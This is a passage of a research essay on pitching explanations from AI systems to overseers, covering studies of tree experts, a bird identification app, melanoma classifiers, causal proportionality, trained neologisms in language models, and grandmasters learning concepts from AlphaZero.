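Research on tree experts suggests that fitting an explanation to an overseer takes more than moving up or down a single hierarchy, the approach described so far. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) studied 24 tree experts from the Chicago area: 5 taxonomists in research and education, 9 landscapers and 10 park maintenance workers. In an earlier study by Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997), these experts had sorted cards with the names of 48 local trees into groups that "go together by nature". They then combined the groups into larger ones, divided them into smaller ones and explained each grouping.

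Most of the groups were based on botany or the trees' form. The taxonomists' arrangement correlated at 0.97 with the scientific classification, and none of their groups reflected a practical purpose. Landscapers had the most practical groups, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The main practical group among the maintenance workers was "weed trees", which spread where nobody wants them, drop branches and make a mess.

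"Weed tree" cuts across botanical groups, so it is neither more general nor more specific than "elm". The experts put the Siberian elm in a weed group 11 times and the American elm once. If a city used an AI system to recommend which trees to remove, "weed tree" might be the most useful reason to give a maintenance worker. The designer couldn't get that concept by moving up or down a botanical hierarchy and would have to choose a different one.

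In the later study, the same experts and 20 students rated how good an example of a tree each species was. Lynch and colleagues then examined what predicted the ratings, holding other factors constant. For the students, familiarity with the tree was almost the only predictor (a correlation of 0.88). The experts as a whole rated tall trees higher (0.54) and weedy ones lower (0.59). A tree's resemblance to other trees mattered less (0.35), although psychologists had usually assumed that such resemblance makes something a typical member of its category.

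The professions' ratings also depended on different features. Weediness was the strongest influence on the maintenance workers' ratings, and height had no reliable influence. Taxonomists and landscapers gave weight to both. These differences were limited, since the average ratings of any two professions still correlated at 0.75 or more. There were only five taxonomists, so the finer comparisons are also uncertain.

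Novices can misinterpret a specific name. The students ranked the Amur maple first of the 48 trees, although few of them had ever heard of it. The experts ranked it 46th, and it is one of the shortest trees on the list. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the students assumed an unknown maple must be much like the maples they knew. An overseer could make the same mistake with an explanation, wrongly thinking they understand a technical term because it contains a familiar word, as a patient might with "pigment network".

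Grouping overseers by country or language would not solve the problem. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) compares American students, American experts and Itzaj Maya people in Guatemala, and notes that differences within a culture were often more striking than those between cultures.

### When experts' categories are less distinct

Expertise does not always make categories more distinct. Tanaka and Taylor discuss a 1984 study by Murphy and Wright, who compared clinical psychologists with child counsellors and undergraduates. The experts' psychological categories were less distinct from one another than those of the two less experienced groups. A designer who assumed that experts always want finer divisions would be wrong about these clinicians.

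Tanaka and Taylor offer several possible reasons for the conflict with their own results. They may have chosen unusually distinct birds and dogs. Alternatively, abstract categories may be structured differently from categories of objects, or experts may organise them differently. The last two reasons matter more for oversight, because judging a system to be deceptive or manipulative is closer to making a psychological assessment than to identifying a robin. A novice may see "deception" and "error" as clearly separate, while an experienced investigator knows how many signs they share.

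The finding limits the argument for fitting but does not refute it. The psychologists still differed from the students, so a single vocabulary might not have suited both. But the designer has to find out how a particular group of experts thinks, rather than assume that anyone with a qualification needs concepts one step down the hierarchy.

### What users of a bird app asked for

Studying birdwatchers can also show what people with different levels of expertise want from an AI system. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven were beginners, six could identify most local birds or had a few years of experience, and seven had more experience or worked with birds.

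The researchers had no access to the app's models, so they mocked up explanations for three real identifications, two of them wrong. One version listed concepts such as "long beak", "black feathers" and "white body", with a number for how much each counted for or against the answer. Others used a heatmap, similar photographs, or boxes that matched parts of the bird to parts of birds in other photographs.

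Users generally liked the concepts because birders identify birds and teach each other in a similar way. But four said the concepts were too general, and one suggested birders' terms such as "rump", "wingbars" and "cap". All four had at least a moderate knowledge of birds. This fits the expert shift, although nine other experienced users did not complain.

The general concepts also explain the answer less well. For example, the app mistook a marsh wren for a house wren. An experienced birder can catch this error from the white eyebrow, which a marsh wren has and a house wren lacks, but not from "white body." However, several of the terms that users proposed name smaller parts of the bird, so users were asking partly for a closer look and only partly for lower-level concepts.

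Users' knowledge of AI mattered as well as their knowledge of birds. Four users found the list of concepts overwhelming, mainly because of the numbers. Three of these four knew little about AI, but their knowledge of birds ranged from slight to extensive. A single scale from novice to expert therefore can't represent both kinds of knowledge. An ornithologist may want precise names for feathers and no coefficients, while a programmer new to birding may want plain names and the coefficients.

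Fourteen of the 20 users preferred the boxes that matched parts of the photographs. One said this version "skips over the whole language issue". A picture avoids the choice between "wing" and "wingbar", but some users couldn't tell what a box was meant to show. Kim and colleagues propose showing the boxes first and adding a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing", when the user taps one. Users and bird experts would help choose which parts of each bird the boxes mark.

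The interviews also contain an argument against fitting concepts to each user. Fourteen users, including beginners, said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. If the app gave beginners only the words they already knew, they couldn't learn words like "wingbar" from it. The explanations would have to stay slightly ahead of what each user knew as they learned.

These wishes were about mock-ups, and what people want may not be what helps them detect a mistake. But the wishes fit what users reported about their actual habits. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), which also reports interviews with 20 users of a bird identification app, found that users accepted the app's answers selectively, after checking them, and that their knowledge of birds affected how they judged the app.

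### Trials with doctors and laypeople

In medicine, the melanoma studies are the best-known attempt to explain in the experts' own terms. Chanda and colleagues designed their 2024 system partly in response to an earlier large trial in which medical professionals mostly ignored the explanations. The new system's explanations raised trust and confidence without reliably improving accuracy. Their 2025 follow-up found a gain in accuracy, but of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

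Both studies compared explanations in dermatologists' terms with no explanation. They show that explanations at the experts' level can help experts. But the clinicians never saw the same reasons in broader words, so the results can't show whether the benefit came from the specialist terms or from having any explanation.

*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that specialist concepts fail laypeople. In the study, 280 non-experts did a skin cancer detection task with help from an imperfect AI system, under five conditions with different kinds of explanation. The results confirmed that a lack of medical knowledge can prevent people from understanding explanations made of medical concepts.

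He and colleagues had hoped to close this gap with analogies. In their example from prostate cancer, the reader first learns that a certain pattern of glands is definitely a sign of cancer, and then that this is like recognising a unicorn by its horn. The reader can understand how strongly the pattern points to cancer without knowing what the glands look like. In the skin cancer trial, however, the analogies did not make people better at judging when to rely on the system. Offering them on demand may even have made people's judgement worse.

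People did somewhat better when they saw only the medical half, without the comparison. It did the most to stop people from rejecting good advice, but it also led some to accept bad advice. So making an explanation easier to follow can raise acceptance without improving judgement. A familiar comparison also gives the layperson nothing to check, since knowing about unicorns doesn't help anyone find a fault in a reading of a skin lesion.

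In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of incorrect explanations. Their 136 participants, whose knowledge of birds varied, first identified birds alone and then saw the AI's advice with an explanation in words or example pictures. Incorrect explanations affected both how people relied on the advice and how well they and the AI performed together. People who think more readily in words also responded differently to the two formats from people who think more readily in pictures, so overseers differ in this way too.

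Earlier work reviewed by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that expertise and trust do not have a simple relationship. In a manufacturing study, more experienced practitioners were more accepting of explanations, while in a chess experiment expertise lowered trust. Spitzer and colleagues also describe a study by Calisto and colleagues that varied how assertively a system worded its explanations for radiologists with different amounts of experience. That comes fairly close to a trial of fitted wording, but assertiveness is a matter of tone, and the same concept can be stated firmly or tentatively.

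### Choosing the level automatically

To fit explanations to each user without writing every version by hand, designers need a program with a hierarchy of concepts and information about what the user knows. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, recommend ontologies for this purpose. An ontology is a formal description of which concepts in a subject fall under which others and how they relate. The program could then make an explanation more general or more specific according to a profile of the user.

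Their small example ontology describes a university. In it, every professor is a researcher with a tenured position, and every researcher is a person with a PhD. Suppose that a system gave somebody access to a laboratory because they are a professor, and the reader doesn't know the term. The program could move up the hierarchy and write "because they are a researcher". That is true, but it suggests that any researcher would get in. Or the program could use the ontology's description of professors and write "because they are a researcher with a tenured position". This longer explanation keeps much more of the reason. Even so, the ontology doesn't rule out researchers with tenured positions who aren't professors.

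The profile is harder to obtain than the hierarchy. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) consider a planning system, such as a robot's, that lacks information about how much its user understands. They represent the user's understanding as a simplified version of the system's model of the task, with some details missing. When the user asks why the robot didn't follow another plan, the system looks for a small set of missing details that would show why that plan fails. It can therefore choose which details to give without asking for the user's job title. But the method assumes that the user's picture is a simplified copy of the system's, and the maintenance workers' category of "weed trees" is not a simplified version of a botanical one.

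A designer can also let readers adjust the explanation. *Interactivity x Explainability* tested interactive explanations of bird identifications with 24 people of varied technical and bird knowledge. Interaction gave them more control and helped them reach relevant information quickly, but it also created new difficulties. The researchers recommend choosing the default view carefully, so somebody still has to decide which level a new user sees first.

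### When new wording makes a new claim

A more fundamental objection is that rewording a reason for its reader can change what it implies about the model. Suppose the melanoma classifier responded to thick, branching lines of pigment. "Atypical pigment network" describes this well enough for a dermatologist. "Unusual dark lines" is true but more general, and a general practitioner might take it to mean that other unusual lines would also have triggered the warning. If they then used it to predict the classifier's output for other moles, they would expect too many warnings.

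"Irregular border" is a worse explanation. A general practitioner may know this sign best, and the lesion may really have an irregular border, but this is a different sign from the branching lines, and the classifier may have ignored it. Altering the image is one way to check. If smoothing the border leaves the melanoma score unchanged and removing the branching lines lowers it, the fitted explanation is false, even if it describes the lesion accurately. A doctor who checked the border would find it irregular and wrongly conclude that the system's reasoning was sound.

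Two users of the bird app raised a related worry when they asked Kim and colleagues whether the concepts would come from the identification process itself or from a separate program that explained the answer afterwards. Rewriting the explanation for each reader adds another step at which the reason can change. Spitzer and colleagues warn that explanations which oversimplify a model can mislead people, and they expect non-experts to be more vulnerable to wrong explanations. The readers who most need a simplified explanation may therefore be the least able to notice its errors.

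This objection applies to some kinds of fitting more than others. Adding a definition or a picture to "atypical pigment network" does not change the claim about the classifier. Moving to a more general concept weakens the claim, which may be acceptable if the reader can see that detail is missing. Replacing the concept with a more familiar one makes a new claim, which the designer would have to test against the model like any other. Keeping the original reason attached to every version would also help. Otherwise, a general practitioner who refers a patient because of an "irregular border" and a dermatologist who reads about a "pigment network" could easily believe that the system had found two independent signs of melanoma.

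## The case for letting the question set the level

A dermatologist may need different levels of explanation on the same morning. When they sort the day's referrals, "suspicious mole" is enough to show that a patient needs an early appointment, but they need "atypical pigment network" to decide whether to cut the mole out. Their knowledge is the same in both cases, so a designer can't choose between the two explanations from a profile of what they know. On this view, the right level depends on the question being asked.

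### How speakers choose between "dog" and "dalmatian"

The idea predates research on the basic level. As Lake recounts in *Taxonomic organization and the basic level*, the psychologist Roger Brown proposed in 1958 that people call a thing by whichever name is functionally most important. Graf, Degen and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?*, using an online game with 28 pairs of players. Both players saw the same three pictures, but only the speaker knew which was the target and typed messages to help the listener pick it.

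When the target was a dalmatian and another picture showed a greyhound, speakers mostly wrote "dalmatian". When no other dog was in view, they mostly wrote "dog". They seldom wrote "animal", even when the other two pictures showed no animals.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Rosch's team, in which students kept using basic names even when the packet contained another object of the same basic kind. The results probably differ because nobody had to act on what those students wrote, whereas a listener in the game who read "dog" would have had to guess between two dogs.

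Graf and colleagues explain the choice with a model that weighs how well a word singles out the target against how costly the word is. It starts from an imaginary listener who hears a word and gives each object a probability in proportion to e^t. Here t is how typical the object is of that word, from 0 to 1, according to ratings from 240 other people. The speaker then gives each word a weight:

weight = (probability that the listener picks the target)^λ × (factor for length and frequency)

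The speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to its weight. The exponent λ sets how much the speaker cares about being understood, and a value of 10.8 fitted the data best. The second factor in the weight is smaller for long or rare words.

Suppose that t is 1 when a word applies to an object and 0 when it doesn't, and that the pictures show a dalmatian (the target), a greyhound and a squirrel. The listener picks the target with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1 + 1), or 0.576, on hearing "dalmatian", and 2.718 / (2.718 + 2.718 + 1), or 0.422, on hearing "dog". Raising both probabilities to the power 10.8 makes the weight of "dalmatian" about 29 times that of "dog". If the length and rarity of "dalmatian" then divide its weight by five (an invented figure), its weight is still nearly six times that of "dog".

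If an elephant replaces the greyhound, both words give a probability of 0.576. Only their cost then differs, and the speaker favors "dog" by five to one. The dalmatian and the speaker's knowledge of dogs are unchanged.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with speakers' choices averaged over each type of context, and at 0.79 for individual targets. Its clearest error was predicting "animal" too often. The model has no built-in preference for basic names, since their shortness and frequency are enough to produce one. Graf and colleagues leave open why basic names are short and frequent, so an advocate of everyday concepts could reply that people shorten the names of the concepts they find most useful. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) later developed the model in *When redundancy is useful* to explain why speakers often say more than the listener needs.

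### The contrast inside a why-question

In the game, the other pictures show which distinctions matter. A why-question has alternatives too, but the person asking often leaves them unspoken. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues illustrate this in *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation* with the bank robber Willie Sutton and an idea from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. When a reporter asked Sutton why he robbed banks, one answer was that banks are where the money is, which explains why he robbed banks and not, say, grocers. Another was that he loved doing it, which explains why he robbed anything at all. Both answers can be true, but each is useless to somebody who meant the other question.

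Elisha and colleagues build such contrasts into tests of heatmaps. They black out the most highlighted parts of an image in steps of 10% and track how the classifier's probabilities change. If a map answers "Why a car?", blacking out those parts should lower the probabilities of cars in general. If it answers "Why a sports car and not a convertible?", probability should shift from sports car to convertible. The maps scored higher on questions about whole groups than on questions about single classes, and the researchers infer that group questions are easier to answer faithfully. But each score has its own formula, so the comparison is loose. The scores also measure how the classifier reacts, not whether a person understands the map.

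### Why "red" is a better answer than "scarlet"

Contrasts show that the level should vary with the question, but not how to find it. Philosophers of causation have a more exact test, called proportionality, by which a good cause is neither too specific nor too general for its effect. Stephen Yablo introduced it in 1992 with the example of a pigeon named Sophie, which James Woodward retells in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021). Sophie, trained to peck only at red things, pecks at a scarlet tile. "Because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since she would also have pecked at a crimson tile.

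In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo states the test using a relation he calls screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Sophie would still peck at a crimson tile, which is red but not scarlet, so "red" screens off "scarlet". Because she wouldn't peck at a blue tile, "coloured" does not screen off "red". A proportional cause screens off every more specific candidate and is not screened off by any more general one. Of these three candidates, only "red" meets both conditions.

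Yablo treats proportionality as a condition for being a cause at all, but many philosophers think that goes too far. If two different settings of a machine both produce the number 6, the actual setting still seems to have caused the 6. Woodward (2021) therefore makes proportionality a matter of degree in his chapter *Proportionality*. His blog post distinguishes the false explanation "because it was coloured", which implies that Sophie would peck at blue, from the incomplete "because it was scarlet", which omits that she would peck at other reds.

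The distinction is useful for oversight. An overly general reason, such as "unusual dark lines", can mislead a doctor about other moles. An overly specific reason correctly explains this case, but the next case may still surprise the doctor. Neither fault depends on how much the doctor knows about skin.

### Applying the test to a classifier

Altering an image can expose a false reason, and it can also find the right level for a true one. Suppose that a skin classifier gives both a diagnosis and a recommendation. A tester edits a photograph of a lesion that has an uneven mesh of dark brown lines, with these invented results:

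| Edit | Diagnosis | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Melanoma | See a doctor |
| Lighten the lines but keep the mesh uneven | Melanoma | See a doctor |
| Replace the mesh with a sign of another skin cancer | Other skin cancer | See a doctor |
| Make the mesh even | Harmless mole | No action |

The best answer to "Why melanoma?" is "atypical pigment network". "Uneven dark brown mesh" is too specific because the shade made no difference, and "sign of skin cancer" is too general because a different sign of skin cancer led to a different diagnosis. For "Why see a doctor?", the best answer is "sign of skin cancer", because either sign would have led to the same advice. The image, the classifier and the reader are the same in both cases, but the test gives a different level for each question.

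The rule is to report the most general concept that passes two checks. Swapping one instance of the concept for another must leave the output unchanged, and removing the concept must change it. Both checks are necessary. Removing all colour would also stop Sophie from pecking, so a tester who used only the removal check might settle for "coloured".

The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* collects several problems with such rules, some of which would matter in real testing. One is that an effect can have unrelated causes. Sophie might also peck if she were given food, tickled on the chin or had her brain stimulated electrically. The most general cause would then be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current", which nobody would offer as an explanation. Philosophers have tried to rule out such lists by requiring the items to be similar or to form a natural kind.

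An odd list of reasons can be the most important finding for an overseer. If the classifier reports melanoma for atypical networks and also for rulers, a rule that admits only tidy concepts could hide its reliance on rulers. Woodward's solution would serve the overseer better because it would treat causes that work through separate pathways as separate variables. The tester would then report the network and the ruler as two reasons, each at its own level.

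Backup causes are another difficulty. If Suzy breaks a window with a rock, but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't, the window would have broken without her throw. The 2024 melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues has the same problem because it infers melanoma from any two signs on its list. If a lesion has three signs, removing any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so a tester who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The proportional answer is "at least two of these three signs", which specifies a number as well as a level.

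Most changes to an image shift a score slightly instead of switching an output on or off. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo discuss such cases in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* on The Brains Blog, where they imagine that one brand of cigarette causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. Naming the brand would score higher on a measure that rewards information about the effect, but a person who only wants to avoid cancer can ignore the brand and not smoke. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest asking how much somebody would pay to learn the extra detail before acting. If a darker mesh raises the melanoma score from 0.86 to 0.90 and the doctor orders a biopsy in either case, knowing the shade is worth nothing to the doctor, but it may be worth a lot to an engineer who suspects that the classifier misses pale melanomas.

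Woodward resists making proportionality depend on individual interests in this way, but a designer can hardly avoid it, because someone has to decide how much the score must differ to count as a change.

### Systems that adjust the level

*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) describes an image classifier that gives a more general label when a specific one is too uncertain. According to Iqbal's *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019), the algorithm takes a hierarchy of labels, the probability of each of the most specific labels and a required accuracy, then looks for the most informative labels that meet that accuracy. Suppose a photograph has a 55% chance of showing a song sparrow and a 40% chance of showing a swamp sparrow. The label "sparrow" has at least a 95% chance of being right, compared with 55% for "song sparrow".

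The user's purpose affects the choice of label only through the required accuracy. The rest of the choice depends on the classifier's uncertainty, so a user who needs the species may still get "sparrow". The method also doesn't specify how general or specific the reasons should be.

When a model answers in free text, evaluators need a way to score such retreats to a more general answer. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit by comparing the answer's path through a hierarchy with the true path. Precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and recall is the share of the true path that the answer covers. Suppose the true path is thing, animal, bird, sparrow, song sparrow. The answer "bird" has three steps, all correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/5. The answer "swamp sparrow" has four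 correct steps out of five, so its precision and recall are both 4/5.

The usual way to combine precision and recall is the harmonic mean, which gives 0.75 for "bird" and 0.8 for "swamp sparrow", so the wrong species scores higher than the correct general answer. That may be acceptable in a quiz but not in a clinic, where a specific but wrong answer could lead to the wrong treatment. The researchers recognise that the right balance of precision and recall depends on the application.

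The models' ranking depended on the score used. In a test on photographs of 10,000 species, LLaVA came last of eight models when only exact answers counted, but it did well on precision because its answers were often vague and seldom wrong. GPT-4 came first on exact answers but lost its lead on precision because it made more specific mistakes. All eight models are now old. The scoring is also imperfect because a program has to place each free-text answer in the hierarchy, and the best version chose exactly the same place as a human in only 47% of the cases checked.

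Fanoos comes closer to letting the question set the level because users can ask for a different level. Bayani and Mitsch (2020) compare it to a microscope, whose user switches between low and high magnification while exploring a sample. They argue that the right level depends on the situation and the goal as well as the user's background. A passenger might ask what a driverless car does when a person steps in front of it, and learn that it brakes at low speed and swerves at high speed. An engineer checking the steering may need the exact motor commands.

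Users can ask Fanoos when a system does something, what it does in a given situation, or in what circumstances two things occur together. They can add "usually" if they want tendencies instead of guarantees. Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes, each covering a range of values for every variable. It calculates what outputs each box could lead to, keeps the relevant boxes and divides them further where necessary. Then it searches a library of descriptions, such as "close to the target position", for a small set that covers the boxes. If the user asks for a more abstract answer, it can use larger boxes or merge neighbouring ones. If no description fits a box, it prints the numerical ranges.

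Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated this on a program that balances a double pendulum and on a model of a computer's processor use. Both have a handful of meaningful input variables, unlike a photograph of a mole. When users ask for guarantees, the answers cover every situation in which the behaviour could occur, and possibly some in which it can't. An overseer who took such an answer as exact might expect the behaviour where it can't occur, just as somebody might wrongly expect Sophie to peck at blue.

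### People like more detail than the question needs

If the question sets the level, people should prefer explanations without superfluous detail, but Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that they often don't. In one experiment, 61 people read a report about a landslide and rated three explanations. The abstract one mentioned a steep slope, the concrete one gave the slope as 37 degrees, and the third added irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the soil. People rated the abstract explanation lowest and the other two about equally. Yet the same people said the irrelevant facts had hardly contributed to the landslide, and they considered "steep slope" at least as much of a cause as "37 degrees".

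A second pair of experiments used short everyday stories. In one story, a driver had an accident after drinking, and people preferred an explanation that listed eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics to one that mentioned an excessive amount of alcohol. Across 12 stories, concrete explanations were rated 77 out of 100 on average and abstract ones 67. This time, adding an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the bar, lowered the rating from 76 to 70. In a later experiment with other stories, irrelevant details again made no difference.

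The preference reversed in favor of abstract explanations when the concrete detail hid the cause. To explain a warehouse fire, people preferred "highly flammable material" to "ethyl chloride". Abstract explanations averaged 83 in such stories, and concrete ones 68. Anyone can see that eight vodka shots are too many, but few people know that ethyl chloride burns easily. Similarly, a dermatologist probably knows what "atypical pigment network" implies, but a patient probably doesn't.

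These results are evidence against stripping every explanation down to what the question strictly requires. They are weaker evidence against letting the question set the level, because people may have had a broader question in mind than the one on the screen. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that an insurance agent wants to understand everything about one accident, while a policymaker wants to prevent the next, and that their participants may have thought more like the agent. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Experiential explanation*, add that concrete stories help people mentally simulate events, which general explanations may not do. As with the bird app, the explanations people like may not be the ones that help them find faults.

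### Faults that nobody has asked about

The policy assumes that the overseer knows what to ask, which is least likely when a system has an unknown fault. A dermatologist would ask "Why melanoma and not a harmless mole?" but would probably not ask "Why melanoma with this ruler in the picture and not without it?" unless they already suspected that the ruler affected the result. Kinney and Lombrozo's approach has the same gap, since nobody can judge how useful a detail is for a decision they don't yet know they face.

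When there is no particular question, the everyday middle level could be the default, as in the layered explanations that Lukyanenko and colleagues suggest. But a level that is convenient for conversation may still leave out the ruler.

Open questions help more because the overseer doesn't have to suspect a cause before asking. An accurate answer to "When do you usually report melanoma?" would include photographs with rulers. A tester could also remove each object from a set of images in turn, without suspecting any particular one. Either method still needs a vocabulary for its findings. Fanoos can describe a situation in words only if its library contains a suitable description, and otherwise it prints numerical ranges. For a photograph, those would be ranges of pixel values, and a dermatologist would learn nothing about a ruler from them.

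## The case for teaching people the model's own concepts

A tester who finds that the skin classifier relies on a ruler can tell a dermatologist, because rulers have a name. But the classifier may also rely on a pattern that nobody has named, such as a particular ratio between the thickness of the pigment lines and the gaps between them. The nearest existing term is "atypical pigment network", but many atypical networks lack this ratio and some ordinary-looking ones have it. A dermatologist given that term would expect some warnings that never came and be surprised by others. A more general or more specific term would not help, because no existing concept matches the pattern. The remaining option is to name the model's own concept and teach it to the overseers.

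### Why existing words may misreport a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines share some concepts, while other concepts belong only to people or only to machines. Their example of a machine's concept comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was unlike anything top players would normally try. Some general pattern on the board presumably led to the move, but nobody has worked out what it was.

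Hewitt and colleagues expect even concepts that look shared to differ on close inspection. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that this is probably not quite what people mean by sentiment. A familiar label encourages researchers to assume they already understand the concept and not look for the differences.

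A new word still has to be at a useful level of generality. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys no information. Hewitt and colleagues argue that words stay in use when they are general enough to reuse and specific enough to inform, which is close to Rosch's account of the basic level. An advocate of new words can therefore accept that middle-level concepts work best, and deny only that we already have the right words for describing a model.

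Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word for a model's concept is more useful than a long description in ordinary language. They accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but they compare using it to living without the word "house" and describing one every time. Short words also combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They think the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen as machines outperform people, rather than close by itself as models improve.

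Evidence from chess supports both sides of that dispute. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero, a program trained without human games. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Human concepts may therefore describe a model least well in the layers closest to its decision.

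A missing concept can also make the known ones look wrong. *Concept frustration* (2026) reports that concepts derived from a model can make familiar concepts relate in ways that contradict what people expect, and that adding the missing concept can remove the contradiction. For example, two signs that dermatologists consider unrelated might be correlated in the skin classifier because both tend to accompany the unnamed ratio.

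### Training a new word into a model

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. To introduce a new word, Hewitt and colleagues give it a new embedding and use the word in requests, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They train only this embedding, until it makes the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent.

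Most of the experiments teach a human concept to the model. Only one tries to teach people a concept of the model's, which is what an overseer needs. The researchers had Gemma, a small Google model, score several of its own answers to each question, and they trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They then used the word to request "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers in Gemma's sense, which averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on Gemma's scale. The difference is modest, but the answers suggested what Gemma scores highly. For a tiramisu recipe, the "good" answer was effusive and the "not good" one was a refusal to give any recipe.

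A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. The researchers measured how far each word moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

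The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, had a stronger model condense the answers into a description, and replaced the word with that description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, but the best single synonyms Gemma offered closed only 39%.

A familiar word can badly mislead an overseer. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produces single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini, a larger model, the median fell from 37 to 4. An overseer who read "lack" in an explanation would be unlikely to guess that it meant "short".

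Longer descriptions can mislead too. The description of the word for wrong answers called for random words, strings of characters and spelling mistakes. It worked as an instruction to the model, closing 127% of the gap, which means the answers were even more wrong than the training examples. But a person who learned the word from this description would watch for gibberish and might overlook a fluent but false answer.

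Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tested the method on another model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for plain English instructions. Their word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for instructions, so the new words had little or no advantage. When a request contained both words, the figures fell to 84.5% for short answers and 23.4% for child-friendly ones. Hewitt and colleagues had found that their words combined quite well, so it is unclear how far new words can be used like ordinary ones.

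Nearly all of these concepts already have English names, which makes them a weak test of the argument. The main exception is a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than its usual ones. The trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the request contained five examples instead. But the experiments taught words only to the model, so they did not test whether a person can learn a new word for a machine's concept.

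### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people learned concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations.

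The researchers first looked for positions where complex concepts were likely to matter. They selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, picked different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected.

The network's activity at any position is a list of numbers, and the researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. A position's score for the concept is the sum of each number times its weight. The researchers looked for weights that score the chosen line above the rejected ones at every step, or below them if the plan is to avoid something. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which sets most of them to zero. In an invented example, if the activity is (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) in the rejected one, the weights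 (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, using only the second number.

A concept found this way might apply to only one position, so the researchers tested whether it could be taught. They looked for other positions in which the same weights separated good lines from poor ones, and used these as puzzles. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles for a concept, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

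To check that the remaining concepts were new, the researchers tried to rebuild each one from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test compares games, so it can't rule out that some players knew an idea but rarely used it.

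The human pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

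| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it states, 6 percentage points, fits 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to that same square. The pawn move weakens the black king's defence, and White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but they admit that this may not capture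 it fully. A player given only this description would probably not find the bishop move.

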